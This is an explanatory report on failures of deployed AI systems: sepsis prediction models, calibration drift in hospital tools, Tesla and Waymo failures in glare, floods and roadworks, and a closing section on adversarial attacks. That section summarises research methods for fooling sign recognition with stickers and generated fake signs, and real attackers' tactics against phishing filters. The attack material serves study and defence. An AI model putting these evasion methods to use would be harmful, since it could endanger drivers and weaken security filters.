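Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection, and early treatment saves lives. Epic Systems, a large American supplier of medical records software, developed a model that repeatedly scores each patient's risk of sepsis from their electronic record. Hundreds of US hospitals adopted it.

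Researchers at the University of Michigan tested Epic's sepsis prediction model on about 38,500 hospitalisations from 2018 and 2019. Its AUROC was 0.63, compared with 0.76 to 0.83 in Epic's documentation, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Epic's widely used sepsis prediction model falls short among Michigan Medicine patients*. The model missed two-thirds of the patients with sepsis, although it raised alerts in 18% of hospitalisations. Only about 12% of the patients it flagged had sepsis.

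Epic disputed the study. In a statement quoted by Jercich in *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*, the company objected that the researchers had picked a low threshold and left out the tuning that a hospital should do before using the model. A higher threshold would have reduced false alarms but caused even more missed cases, without changing the AUROC.

Epic also argued that the model would probably have caught 183 patients who might otherwise have been missed. These patients had sepsis but had not received antibiotics in time. The model flagged 6,971 hospitalisations in all, so staff would have had to check about 38 flagged patients to find one of the 183.

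Karandeep Singh, one of the Michigan researchers, attributed the gap between the two sets of figures to how sepsis was defined. In University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, he explains that Epic counted cases billed as sepsis and dated the onset from when a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics. He said this definition was imprecise and not the one that matters to patients, though Epic's analysis was not wrong.

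The timing of the model's scores was very important. *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment* (Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues, 2024) tested the model on 77,582 Michigan hospitalisations, 4.9% of which involved sepsis. It compared the model's performance using all its scores, only those from before the patient met the criteria for sepsis, and only those from before any sign that clinicians suspected sepsis. These signs included antibiotics, fluids, a blood culture or a test for lactate, which can rise in sepsis.

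| Scores used | AUROC | Sepsis cases flagged | Share of alarms that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| All, up to discharge | 0.87 | 79% | 16% |
| Before the patient met the sepsis criteria | 0.62 | 38% | 8% |
| Before any sign of treatment | 0.47 | 20% | 5% |

In the last row, an alarm was about as informative as picking a patient at random. In 85% of sepsis cases, clinicians had ordered a test or treatment before the patient met the criteria, so a model can score well by detecting signs of clinicians' suspicion in the record, which is little use as an early warning. Some of the fall may also be because the record contains little information early in a stay.

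According to Becker's Hospital Review's *Epic's AI sepsis model faces hurdles, study finds*, an Epic spokesperson replied that other organisations had studied the model in clinical use and reported benefits for patients. Kamran and colleagues' retrospective test can't rule out such benefits, because it measured the model's predictions and not the effect of its alerts on care.

The model's performance also varied between hospitals. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* gives a range of 0.47 to 0.83 across outside evaluations. The lowest figure matches Kamran and colleagues' strictest test, so differences in method explain part of the range. A study of nine hospitals, described in the University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors*, found that the model performed worse where sepsis, cancer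 and multiple illnesses were more common. Sepsis may be harder to distinguish from other problems in patients who are already very ill.

In April 2020, the University of Michigan's hospital switched off its sepsis model because of false alerts. Finlayson, Subbaswamy and colleagues (2021), in *The Clinician and Dataset Shift in Artificial Intelligence*, explain that COVID-19 had changed the relationship between fever and bacterial sepsis. This was a concept shift, since the same temperature was now less likely to indicate bacterial sepsis. According to the University of Michigan's *Study of 24 U.S. hospitals shows onset of COVID-19 led to spike*, alerts also rose sharply across those hospitals, even though cancelled operations had reduced the number of patients.

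### The model or the records?

Santoro (2026), in *When AI Fails, What Actually Failed*, argues that the sepsis model's failure at Michigan began in the records it received. In his account, staff entered laboratory values and vital signs late, or in fields the model couldn't read, and a clinician relying on the same records would have been misled too. He gives no figures for how much was missing or late. Kamran and colleagues' results also point to a problem with the model, because clinicians usually acted before the patient met the criteria. (They could, of course, see the patient as well as the record.)

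Comparing two versions of the model provides better evidence. Epic released a second version in November 2022, and Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested it on 227,091 hospital visits at four US health systems. The first version kept running in the background, so both versions scored the same patients. The first version's AUROC ranged from 0.65 to 0.84 and the second's from 0.82 to 0.92, and the second did better at every site. Poor records alone therefore can't explain the first version's results, though they may have contributed.

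The table gives the second version's results. At each site, the researchers set the threshold so that the model caught 60% of sepsis cases.

| | Michigan | Oregon | Emory | MetroHealth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AUROC | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| Threshold (0–100) | 14 | 29 | 37 | 35 |
| Share of flagged patients with sepsis | 13% | 26% | 25% | 20% |

Emory's threshold of 37 would have caught far fewer than 60% of the cases at Michigan, so a hospital can't just copy another's threshold. When Wong and colleagues counted only scores from before clinicians showed signs of suspecting sepsis, the AUROC was still 0.80 to 0.90. The second version therefore depends much less on signs that clinicians already suspect sepsis.

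False alarms remained common. Staff would have to deal with 21 to 35 alerts to catch one case that would develop within 12 hours. The study also left out patients who met the sepsis criteria in their first hour without a blood count, because the model's scores are unreliable at that point. These patients made up 10% to 30% of sepsis cases, depending on the site.

Two changes probably helped the second version. Each health system tuned it on its own past patients before using it, whereas the first version had fixed weights. Epic also trained it on a newer clinical definition of sepsis, as *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* explains, and Wong and colleagues judged it by the same definition. The team didn't test an untuned copy, so the benefit of tuning is unknown. In August 2025, more than 100 healthcare organisations were still using the first version.

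### Four systems left unchanged

Most evaluations give one performance figure for a whole period, which can hide a decline within it. Kopanitsa (2026), in *Validation is not enough*, followed four systems at one large healthcare organisation for 18 to 24 months after deployment. Nobody retrained them or changed their inputs, thresholds or purpose during that time, so any change in performance had to come from the data or the way staff worked. Each system made between 68,000 and 1.24 million predictions.

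Kopanitsa compared three periods: validation before deployment, the first six months of use, and all later use. The table lists the results in that order.

| System | What it predicts | AUROC | Calibration slope |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Transfer of a ward patient to intensive care within 24 hours | 0.82, 0.81, 0.78 | 1.01, 0.88, 0.71 |
| B | Sepsis in emergency and ward patients | 0.80, 0.79, 0.75 | 0.99, 0.86, 0.69 |
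| C | A diagnosis in outpatients, mainly from laboratory tests | 0.84, 0.83, 0.82 | 1.02, 0.93, 0.85 |
| D | A bad outcome within 30 days, from scans | 0.86, 0.83, 0.79 | 1.03, 0.95, 0.89 |

The calibration slope comes from fitting a line between the risks a model states and the outcomes that follow. The line uses log-odds, where a probability p becomes ln(p / (1 − p)):

log-odds of the outcome = a + b × log-odds stated by the model

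A perfectly calibrated model has an intercept a of 0 and a slope b of 1. A slope below 1 means the stated risks are too extreme. In the last period, System A's intercept fell to −0.36 and its slope was 0.71. If both numbers describe the same line, a stated risk of 5% then corresponded to a real risk of about 8%, and a stated risk of 80% to about 65%.

This kind of change preserves the ranking of patients, so a hospital that monitors only the AUROC won't notice it. But if doctors act whenever the predicted risk passes a fixed level, they will act on a different group of patients than the hospital intended.

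Kopanitsa concludes that calibration worsened before ranking did. Systems A and B fit this conclusion well, since in the first six months their AUROC fell by only 0.01, which is within the margin of error, while their calibration slopes fell by 0.13. System D does not fit it, because its AUROC fell by 0.03 in the same period while its slope of 0.95 was still statistically compatible with 1. AUROC and calibration slope are also on different scales, so a larger fall in one isn't necessarily more serious.

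### Missing data, late data and different patients

Kopanitsa then looked for changes associated with the loss of calibration. Some were changes in the patients, such as their age or how many had the outcome. Others were changes in the data reaching the model: the share of inputs that were missing, how late inputs arrived, and which were available at all. The table shows how strongly each change was associated with the calibration slope. The coefficients are standardised so that readers can compare them, and a more negative number means a stronger association with worse calibration.

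| Change | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Missing inputs | −0.42 | −0.38 | −0.24 | −0.21 |
| Late data | −0.35 | −0.27 | −0.08 | −0.23 |
| Change in available inputs | −0.22 | −0.34 | −0.19 | −0.37 |
| Share of patients with the outcome | −0.18 | −0.16 | −0.07 | −0.08 |
| Patient demographics | −0.05 | −0.04 | −0.03 | −0.06 |

The decline was more strongly linked to missing and late data than to changes in the patients. In systems A and B, the inputs most often missing were recent vital signs, pending laboratory results and unfinished notes. These are often the inputs that show a patient has just got worse. When Kopanitsa pooled the systems and left each one out in turn, measures of data flow raised R² by 0.21 to 0.28, compared with 0.05 to 0.07 for measures of the patients.

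The link with patients may be weak partly because the patient population hardly changed. The share of system A's patients who had the outcome stayed between 8.7% and 9.1%, and the ranges for the other systems were similarly narrow. A study of this organisation can't show the effect of a change as large as the COVID-19 pandemic, which led the hospital at Michigan to switch a model off.

The associations also don't establish a cause. Each system supplied only about 18 to 24 monthly figures, and two things that drift over the same two years tend to be correlated. But Kopanitsa found that changes in the data flow tended to come before the loss of performance, which makes a causal link more plausible. The pattern also held in several alternative versions of the analysis.

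A successful alert can also make a model look worse than it is. Suppose system A correctly gives 100 patients a 30% risk of needing intensive care, and the ward team responds and prevents a third of the transfers. Only 20 patients are transferred instead of 30, so the model appears to have overestimated the risk. Kopanitsa acknowledges this feedback but didn't model it, so part of the measured decline in system A could come from staff using the system well. For sepsis, an alert can instead make the model look better than it is, if it prompts doctors to order the tests and antibiotics that later count as evidence of sepsis.

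Kopanitsa warns against assuming that the declines would be the same size elsewhere. All four systems belonged to one organisation, and the study does not disclose their names or local details, so outsiders can't check whether a particular software update or change in procedure explains a drop. The study also measured only predictions, not whether patients were harmed.

Watching for missing and late data is faster than checking calibration. A hospital can see at once that a blood result is missing, but the outcomes needed to check calibration took up to two weeks to arrive for system B and up to eight weeks for system C.

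### Eye photographs that nobody can grade

Image-based systems can also have missing data, when photographs are too poor to grade. Thailand's national programme uses a model to screen people with diabetes for damage to the retina, and Beede and colleagues studied its use in clinics in 2020. Kopanitsa lists ungradable photographs, delays in the queue, and differences between operators and sites among the warning signs that a programme like this can monitor.

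A test set of only clear photographs would not reveal the first of these problems. Suppose a model detects 90% of diseased eyes in the photographs it can grade, but a fifth of all photographs are too dark or blurred to grade. If poor photographs are equally common among healthy and diseased eyes, the model detects only 0.8 × 0.9 = 72% of cases. The clinic can make up the difference by sending everyone with a poor photograph to a specialist. However, out of 1,000 people screened, 200 would then need an appointment only because their photograph was poor, and some may not be able to travel or wait. The programme's success then depends as much on the room, the camera and the wait for an appointment as on the model.

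### Systems that held up

Epic's second sepsis model is a recent example of a medical system that performed about as well in use as its maker reported. Epic's internal tests gave an AUROC of 0.83 to 0.86, and the four health systems measured 0.82 to 0.92. Local tuning is one likely reason. The patients also mattered, because sepsis that begins later in a hospital stay is harder to predict. The model did best at Emory and MetroHealth, where most patients with sepsis already had it in the emergency department.

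The tests also began as soon as each site installed the model and covered only two months at Emory and four at Michigan. Their results don't contradict Kopanitsa's study, in which three of the four systems lost just 0.01 of AUROC in their first six months and larger losses came later. Wong and colleagues had more than a year of data from both Oregon and MetroHealth, but they reported one figure for the whole period, which could hide a gradual decline.

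Sepsis Watch, a model from Duke University's health system, may also have transferred well. *Evaluating sepsis watch generalizability through multisite external validation* (Valan, Prakash and colleagues, 2025) tested it in a new community setting. Wong and colleagues cite that study and list Sepsis Watch among the models whose reported performance is generally better than the second Epic model's.

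Of Kopanitsa's four systems, C held up best, with an AUROC only 0.02 lower in the last period than in validation. It served outpatients, and its inputs were missing less often than those of the two acute care systems. It also showed its result during a diagnostic review instead of interrupting staff with an alert, which may have given it less influence on their behaviour. Because C was the only such system, we can't tell which of these differences mattered.

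Nobody knows whether deployed models more often decline or stay stable. Abdelqader, Alkhateeb and colleagues (2026) write in *From Algorithm to Bedside* that most AI tools in clinical use are never systematically re-evaluated. The hospitals that publish results tend to have research staff and good records, and they may be better than average at noticing when a model needs attention.

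## How have driving systems failed in glare, floods and roadworks?

Companies that put automated driving systems on American roads must report certain crashes to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA). When they recall software, they must also describe the defect, and NHTSA publishes the description. Driving failures therefore leave a better public record than most failures of medical models.

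A driving system can fail at several points. Glare or fog can degrade what its sensors pick up. Even when the sensors work well, the software can misread a very unusual scene. It can also recognise a hazard and still respond wrongly. Some systems have a monitor that should detect when the sensors have become unreliable, and the monitor can fail too. Each failure needs a different repair, so a better camera won't help if the car already detects a flood but drives into it anyway.

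### Tesla's cameras in glare and dust

Tesla's Full Self-Driving (FSD) steers and brakes, but a human driver has to supervise it and take over when necessary. It relies on cameras alone. In mid-2021, Tesla began phasing out radar, which is much less affected by fog and dust than cameras are. At the same time, it added software meant to detect when the cameras' view is poor and warn the driver.

NHTSA opened an inquiry into Tesla's Full Self-Driving (FSD) in October 2024 after four crashes in poor visibility. In one of them, a Model Y hit and killed a pedestrian, according to *Feds Question Using Tesla FSD in Fog or Sun Glare*. By March 2026 the agency had identified nine crashes, one of them fatal. *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026), which closed the first stage of the inquiry, reports that in the crashes NHTSA reviewed, FSD either did not detect common conditions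 that impaired its cameras, such as glare and airborne dust, or did not warn the driver until immediately before the crash. Tesla's answers also revealed further crashes in similar conditions. In each of those, FSD lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it.

A warning just before a crash is nearly useless. Suppose a car is travelling at 65 mph, or 29 metres per second, towards a stopped vehicle. If the driver needs 2.5 seconds to take over, and braking then slows the car by 7 metres per second every second, the car needs

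29 × 2.5 + 29² / (2 × 7) ≈ 133 metres

to stop. It covers that distance in 4.6 seconds, so the warning has to come at least that long before the impact, and earlier still if the driver has looked away. In thick fog the cameras may not show the stopped vehicle at 133 metres. The software then has to recognise the fog itself, because it has no obstacle to react to.

Tesla started work on an improved detector on 28 June 2024, the day after it reported the fatal crash to NHTSA and seven months after the crash itself. By Tesla's own analysis, the update might have affected three of the nine crashes if it had been installed in the cars. It might not have prevented even those three, and the other six would presumably have happened anyway. NHTSA did not know when Tesla had released the update or which cars had received it.

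On 18 March 2026 NHTSA upgraded the inquiry to an engineering analysis covering about 3.2 million vehicles. In the opening document, which has the same title as the closing one (NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026)), the agency also expresses doubts about the updated detector and adds six recent incidents for study.

The nine crashes show that the failure happens, but not how often. Tesla told NHTSA that limitations in its data and labelling kept it from identifying crashes consistently, and the agency believes this could have led to under-reporting. A crash rate also requires the number of miles driven. In a letter of 2 July, *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026), NHTSA asked Tesla for monthly mileage with FSD on and off.

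### Tesla's case for cameras

Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, has argued that radar makes driving less safe because it adds more noise than information. He told the editor of the news site Electrek that cameras with high-resolution radar would be better than cameras alone, but that no such radar existed at the time. Electrek's *NHTSA targets Tesla’s ‘Radar Saves Us’ document in FSD crash probe* (2026) states that such radars have been available for years.

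Musk's argument is somewhat persuasive in clear weather, when the cameras work well and a false radar reading can make a car brake unnecessarily. It is much weaker in glare or fog, when the cameras are the noisy sensor. Tesla said in April 2025 that a technique called direct photon counting had eliminated the glare problem. Even if it has, the technique wouldn't obviously help in fog or dust, which scatter light before it reaches the camera.

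In its July letter, NHTSA raised the possibility that drivers in the nine crashes did not know that FSD was impaired or that they were responsible for stepping in. It asked why Tesla had changed the "FSD Degraded" alert from red to yellow in 2024 and removed the chime. It also asked Tesla to explain public statements such as Musk's "Tesla FSD can operate in all conditions". (Tesla's website says in a footnote that drivers must actively supervise the system.)

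The detector is a classifier with a threshold, and the agency treats it as one in several of its questions, asking how many alarms were right and wrong, where Tesla set the threshold, and how many examples of fog, glare and dust were in the training and test data. If the threshold is too low, drivers may learn to ignore the alerts. Real examples matter because artificial fog was a poor guide to real fog in Agnihotri and colleagues' tests on street scenes.

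NHTSA also asked Tesla for all the material behind an internal document titled "Radar Saves Us". Electrek infers from the title that Tesla knew radar would detect what cameras miss, but the document's contents aren't public. Tesla's answers were due on 12 August. NHTSA ends an engineering analysis by either closing the case or pressing for a recall, and it seems to have done neither by early December 2026.

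### A flooded road in San Antonio

On 20 April 2026, a driverless Waymo taxi with nobody inside came to a flooded stretch of a 40 mph road in San Antonio, Texas. Navarro and Clayton (2026) report in *Waymo recalls almost 3,800 robotaxis after flooding incident in San Antonio* that the water carried the car into a creek. Another empty Waymo had become stranded in floodwater in the city earlier that month.

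Waymo recalled 3,791 vehicles because, on faster roads, they "may slow but not stop" when they detect a lane that may be too flooded to cross, the company reported in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026). The car in San Antonio had detected the water and continued at a lower speed. Its sensors and recognition software had therefore provided enough information to justify stopping, and the failure was in how the car responded.

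Waymo left the space for the cause blank, but a simple calculation shows how a car could detect a flood and still drive on. Let p be the probability that the water is too deep, C the cost of driving into deep water, and c the cost of stopping for shallow water. Driving on has an expected cost of pC and stopping has an expected cost of (1 − p)c, so the car should stop when

p > c / (c + C)

If driving into deep water is 99 times as bad as stopping needlessly, the car should stop whenever the probability of deep water is above 1%. On a fast road, where following traffic may hit a stationary car, a needless stop might be ten times as bad, which would raise the threshold to about 9%. A system that overestimates the danger of stopping, or underestimates the danger of water, will drive into floods it has correctly detected. Slowing down does little good if the car still ends up in deep water.

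On the day of the accident, Waymo restricted where and when its cars could drive while it worked on a permanent repair. In late May, it suspended service in six cities because cars were still driving on flooded roads, and footage from Atlanta showed one in water almost up to its headlights, according to Semafor's *Waymo suspends services in six US cities after flooding* (2026).

In November, Waymo robotaxis caused trouble in San Francisco by stopping. Engadget's *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck on flooded* (2026) describes one that stopped in a flooded crosswalk while traffic drove around it, and several that blocked intersections. Stopping is usually a safer mistake than driving on, but a blocked intersection can delay an ambulance.

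### Closed freeways

Waymo's second recall of 2026 covered 3,871 vehicles that could drive on freeways without a driver. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), which Waymo last amended on 2 July, gives the dates and causes. In Phoenix, one car on 11 April and five on 19 April failed to recognise ramp-closure signs and drove past them into planned construction zones. On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones marking a closed lane and into lanes where construction was under way.

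Waymo says its cars entered the Bay Area construction zones because they failed to recognise them, gave too much priority to avoiding other freeway hazards, or both. A car that swerves around a slow truck into a coned-off lane may have recognised the cones but given priority to avoiding the truck, and training it on more pictures of cones wouldn't correct that.

All 13 entries happened on three days. The cars run much the same software, so if one misreads a closure, the next will probably misread it too. Errors on photographs from a single wildlife camera cluster in the same way. Human drivers also make mistakes at confusing closures, but they vary more, and some will notice the signs.

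The repair made the software better at recognising construction zones, gave them higher priority and made cars slow down when they might be in one. Waymo began returning to freeways on 25 June, and every driverless car had the new software by 29 June. In November, three Waymos entered an active construction closure on US Route 101 near Burlingame, California. Another tried to pass police cars that were deliberately slowing traffic on a freeway.

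California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred driverless Waymos from the state's freeways on 11 November, calling them an "imminent hazard to public safety". CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents* reports that the ban will last until Waymo shows it has corrected the problem. Waymo replied that the Route 101 entries caused no injuries or collisions, and it also restricted freeway driving in its other markets. The new entries show that the summer's repair was incomplete, although public records don't show whether the cars failed to detect the closure or again gave it too little weight.

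### Separating the causes

No attacker caused any of these failures, unlike those that researchers have produced with altered road signs. Otherwise the cases have little in common:

| Case | Degraded sensing | Rare scene | Wrong response | Failure to notice poor conditions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tesla, glare and dust | Yes | No, NHTSA calls the conditions common | Yes, FSD drove on | Yes, or too late |
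| Waymo, San Antonio flood | None reported | Yes | Yes | No, the car detected the water |
| Waymo, Phoenix ramps | None reported | Fairly rare | Yes, because the cars missed the signs | Yes, the cars missed the closure |
| Waymo, Bay Area cones in May | None reported | Fairly rare | Yes | Possibly |

The "rare scene" column is partly a judgement. Roadworks are common, but their layout changes from night to night, so a system can be trained on thousands of them and still encounter an arrangement of cones and signs unlike any in its training data. Glare is also common, so a lack of opportunities to record it can't explain Tesla's problem.

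### Operating limits

An operating limit restricts a system to the conditions in which its developers have reason to trust it. Engineers call the full set of permitted conditions the operational design domain. It can specify road types, areas, speeds, times of day and weather. A limit keeps the model away from inputs it handles badly, but doesn't make the model more robust.

With limits based on maps and forecasts, the car doesn't need to recognise the danger. After the San Antonio flood, Waymo changed its maps and added weather restrictions to keep cars off fast roads with a high risk of flooding. Waymo owns the cars, so it could apply the new limits to all of them on the same day. The Phoenix closures were planned, so Waymo could in principle have marked them on the map before any car arrived.

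Forecasts miss some floods, however, and no map shows a police car that has just started slowing traffic. In such cases the car itself has to detect that it has left its permitted conditions, so the problem of recognition remains. It also needs somewhere safe to go. When Waymo paused its San Francisco service in the November storm, some cars were already stopped in the road.

Tesla relies much more on the driver to keep the system within its limits. Owners can turn FSD on across a wide range of roads and weather, and the degradation detector is supposed to warn them when the cameras can no longer see well enough. If the detector fails, the driver may not realise that the car has passed a limit. That mistake is more likely when Tesla advertises that the system works in "whiteout conditions", one of the statements NHTSA asked about.

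### Good averages and rare failures

Waymo's published crash rates are much lower than those of human drivers. In June 2026 its safety page reported 92% fewer crashes causing serious injury or worse, as quoted in *Waymo recalls over 3,800 robotaxis that might drive onto closed freeways* (Dent, 2026). By November the company's figures were 95% fewer serious-injury crashes and 82% fewer injury crashes overall, according to *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* (Potter). These are Waymo's own comparisons, but the differences are too large to dismiss over some imprecision in the human benchmark.

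Such figures are compatible with a serious weakness in rare conditions, because a crash rate is an average over miles:

overall rate = (1 − s) × rate in ordinary conditions + s × rate in rare conditions

where s is the share of miles driven in rare conditions. The table uses invented rates, in crashes per 100 million miles.

| | Ordinary conditions | Rare conditions | Overall, s = 0.1% | Overall, s = 5% |
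|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human drivers | 100 | 300 | 100.2 | 110 |
| Driving system | 10 | 1,000 | 11.0 | 59.5 |

When one mile in 1,000 is driven in rare conditions, the system has 89% fewer crashes than people overall, even though it crashes more than three times as often as they do in those conditions. If it expands to places where 5% of miles are driven in such conditions, it has only 46% fewer crashes. Above about 11%, it would crash more often than people. This change in the mix of conditions is called covariate shift, and it can happen without any change to the software.

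Operating limits also affect the comparison. If a company keeps its cars parked during storms, its crash rate excludes driving in storms, while the human rate includes it unless the benchmark covers the same roads in the same weather. Passengers still face the lower crash rate because the cars avoid those storms, but that rate doesn't show how the cars would drive in them.

Many of the failures in the recalls would not appear in an injury rate. The car in the creek was empty, and Waymo reported no collisions on Route 101. A car that enters a closed lane adds no injuries to the count if the lane is deserted or if a worker steps aside just in time. Regulators therefore have good reason to act on such entries before anyone is hurt.

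Even a large fleet collects little evidence about rare conditions. The Miami Herald's *Waymo recalls thousands of its driverless cars after some failed to avoid* (2026) cites Waymo data from 170 million driverless miles. If one mile in 10,000 involved a flooded road, the cars drove 17,000 miles on flooded roads. Suppose they had no crashes on those miles. If crashes are independent and occur at a constant rate r per mile, the probability of no crashes in m miles is exp(−rm), which falls to 5% when r is about 3/m. The true rate could therefore still be as high as about one crash every 5,700 miles of flooded road.

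FSD's average is harder to interpret because a crash rate for a supervised system measures the software and the driver together. Attentive drivers correct many of the software's mistakes before they cause crashes. In fog or glare, the driver may also see poorly and so be least able to help when the cameras fail.

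## Have attackers used altered inputs against deployed systems?

Attackers regularly alter spam, phishing pages and malware to get them past deployed filters, but researchers who have looked for documented real attacks that used a model's gradient have not found any. All the published evidence on altered road signs comes from researchers.

The evidence comes in three grades. A laboratory attack on a research model shows that an altered input can cause an error. A researcher's test on a commercial product shows whether the error still occurs in a complete system whose workings the attacker can't inspect. Use by a real attacker shows that someone considered the method worth the effort.

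### What an altered road sign must survive

Editing an image file lets an attacker control every pixel that reaches the model. Putting stickers on a road sign gives less control, because the stickers change only the sign's surface, which a camera then photographs from a moving car.

*Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Visual Classification* (Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues, 2017) lists the obstacles to fooling a classifier with an altered road sign. The sign's size and shape in the picture change with distance and angle. Light and weather change its colours, and there may be dirt on the sign or the lens. A camera can't register a very faint pattern, and a printer can't reproduce every colour exactly. A car also takes many pictures as it approaches, so an attack that works in only one of them may achieve nothing.

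To overcome these obstacles, they searched for a single pattern that worked on average across photographs taken in many conditions. They limited it to small patches that looked like graffiti or abstract art, which drivers would probably ignore.

### Stickers on a stop sign

Eykholt and colleagues built two sign classifiers and attacked them with full access to their weights. They put black and white stickers on a real stop sign and photographed it from 15 positions, 5 to 40 feet away. One classifier labelled it a 45 mph speed limit sign in all 15 photographs and in 84.8% of the frames they sampled from a video filmed from a car travelling at up to 20 mph. Stickers in a different style worked from only ten of the 15 positions.

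These were laboratory results, although the sign and car were real. The researchers cropped each picture around the sign by hand before classifying it. When they cropped at random, keeping most of the sign in view, the stickers produced the intended wrong label about 70% of the time.

A car first has to find the sign in the whole scene, using a model called a detector. *Adversarial camera stickers* (2019) describes an early dispute over whether this protects cars. One group argued in 2017 that printed attacks would not work in realistic conditions, and other researchers soon produced some that worked. The first group then showed that leading detectors still recognised the stop sign with stickers on it. Eykholt and colleagues responded with an improved attack that fooled a detector.

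Distance still limits such attacks. In *The Outline of Deception* (2025), printed patterns succeeded less often as the camera moved away. The researchers printed them on A4 paper, which is much smaller than a real sign, so the test may exaggerate the effect of distance.

### Four commercial cars

*Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs* (2019) reports that altered signs consistently fooled a commercial sign-recognition system in real driving conditions. One vulnerable system doesn't show how common the weakness is, so for *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition* (2024), Wang, Xie and colleagues tested four cars from a list of five recent models: the Tesla Model 3, Toyota Camry, Nissan Sentra, Mazda CX-30 and Hyundai Tucson. Under an agreement with the manufacturers, they don't say which four.

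The researchers couldn't inspect the cars' software, so they designed patterns to fool two research models and relied on the same patterns to fool the cars. They used three published methods to make six patterns for each type of sign. They then drove each car past each altered sign three times and checked whether the car's display showed the sign. All the cars recognised the unaltered signs every time.

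| Car | Sign | Remembers a sign once seen | Runs in which the attack hid the sign |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Stop | No | 0 of 18 |
| 2 | Stop | Yes | 6 of 18 |
| 2 | 25 mph limit | Yes | 0 of 18 |
| 3 | 25 mph limit | Yes | 0 of 18 |
| 4 | 25 mph limit | Yes | 0 of 18 |

Two patterns hid the stop sign from car 2 in all three runs, and the other 28 combinations of pattern, car and sign failed every time. The overall success rate was 6.7%, while the original papers reported an average transfer success rate of 51.6%. The published rates also poorly predicted which method would work. The method with the highest published rate, 89.8%, never succeeded, while one with a published rate of 18.9% produced one of the two successful patterns.

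Three runs are weak evidence about any single combination, since an attack that works 60% of the time would still fail three times in a row about 6% of the time. All the failures together are better evidence that these attacks rarely transfer to commercial cars. Wang and colleagues estimate that their results apply to at least a third of the sign-recognition systems sold in the United States in 2023. The estimate is generous because it counts every car sold by all five candidate brands, including the one they didn't test.

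### Cars that remember signs

Wang and colleagues displayed a sign in front of each of the four cars for one to three seconds, hid it for up to a minute, and then drove past the spot. Cars 2, 3 and 4 had stored the sign and still responded as if it were there.

To hide a sign from such a car, an attack has to work throughout the approach, because one clear view is enough for the car to store the sign. A fake sign has to fool the car only once. Suppose the approach consists of m intervals, each long enough for the car to store a sign, and the attack works in each interval with probability f, independently of the others. Then

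chance of hiding a real sign = f^m

chance of faking a sign = 1 − (1 − f)^m

With f at 0.5 and five intervals, an attacker has a 3% chance of hiding a sign and a 97% chance of faking one. Wang and colleagues applied this reasoning to attacks that hide signs from research models, where the attacker has full access to the models. The estimated success of two attack methods fell from about 57% and 48% to below 7%.

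The independence assumption probably exaggerates the difference. The sign and the light change little during one approach, so an attack that works in one interval is more likely to work in the next. Memory also can't fully explain why most attacks failed, because the only car fooled was car 2, which had this memory, and car 1 resisted every pattern without it.

The low test speed also made it harder to hide the sign. Wang and colleagues drove at 5 mph on the roof of a parking structure, starting about 50 metres from the sign. The approach takes 22 seconds at that speed but less than 4 seconds at 30 mph. If an attack works in 80% of one-second intervals, the formula gives a 0.7% chance of hiding the sign for all 22 intervals and a 41% chance for four. Some attacks that failed on the roof might therefore work on a road.

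### Signs that only the car recognises

In *T2I-Based Physical-World Appearance Attack against Traffic Sign Recognition Systems in Autonomous Driving*, Ma, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested fake signs on two commercial cars. They used an image generator to make pictures that a car would read as a sign but a person would not. They drove each car past the pictures ten times per scenario, and the attack succeeded in 97% of the runs. The cars' displays showed a 5 km/h speed limit or a children-crossing sign that didn't exist.

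The pictures worked because people and models rely on different cues. In a separate test with stop signs, people recognised only 19% of the pictures after the lettering was removed, but a research model still recognised 82%. The pictures were still somewhat conspicuous. Of 121 people who judged them, 21% thought they showed a real sign, and only 41% thought such a picture was likely to appear in daily life.

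This high success rate fits Wang and colleagues' argument that faking a sign is easier than hiding one. Ma and colleagues recorded only what appeared on the displays, so the result doesn't show that either car would have braked. In a driving simulator, however, their fake stop sign made the car stop in all ten runs.

### Spam and phishing

In *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients*, Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues (2022) argue that real attackers use simple tactics, and that companies have therefore given little priority to defences against calculated perturbations. When the team presented the paper in 2023, they reported searching the AI Incident Database, a public collection of AI failures, and finding no case involving adversarial examples.

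They also obtained data from a security company whose deployed model detects phishing websites. In July 2022 the model gave uncertain results for about 9,000 phishing pages. The vast majority were unlike anything in its training data. The researchers examined a few of the others and found tricks known for decades.

Deployed systems also have defences besides the model. Facebook's spam system has several layers, each combining machine learning with other techniques. The first layers block attacks at scale, including those that send many trial messages to learn what gets through. An attacker has to pass every layer, and the system doesn't return its decision immediately, which makes trial and error harder.

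Apruzzese and colleagues also argue that a sensible attacker uses the method that works with the least effort. In a 2021 competition, teams altered phishing pages to evade a detector they couldn't inspect, using as few trial submissions as possible. The winners needed 320 submissions but were the last team to finish, while the third-placed team needed 608 and was the first to finish. Both relied only on their knowledge of phishing. Counting submissions, as researchers usually do, therefore leaves out the attackers' time and skill.

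The argument about effort also applies to road signs. Anyone who wants drivers to miss a stop sign can cover it or take it down. Adding a calculated pattern to the sign is worth the extra effort only if the attacker wants to fool cars without people noticing.

### Malware on real machines

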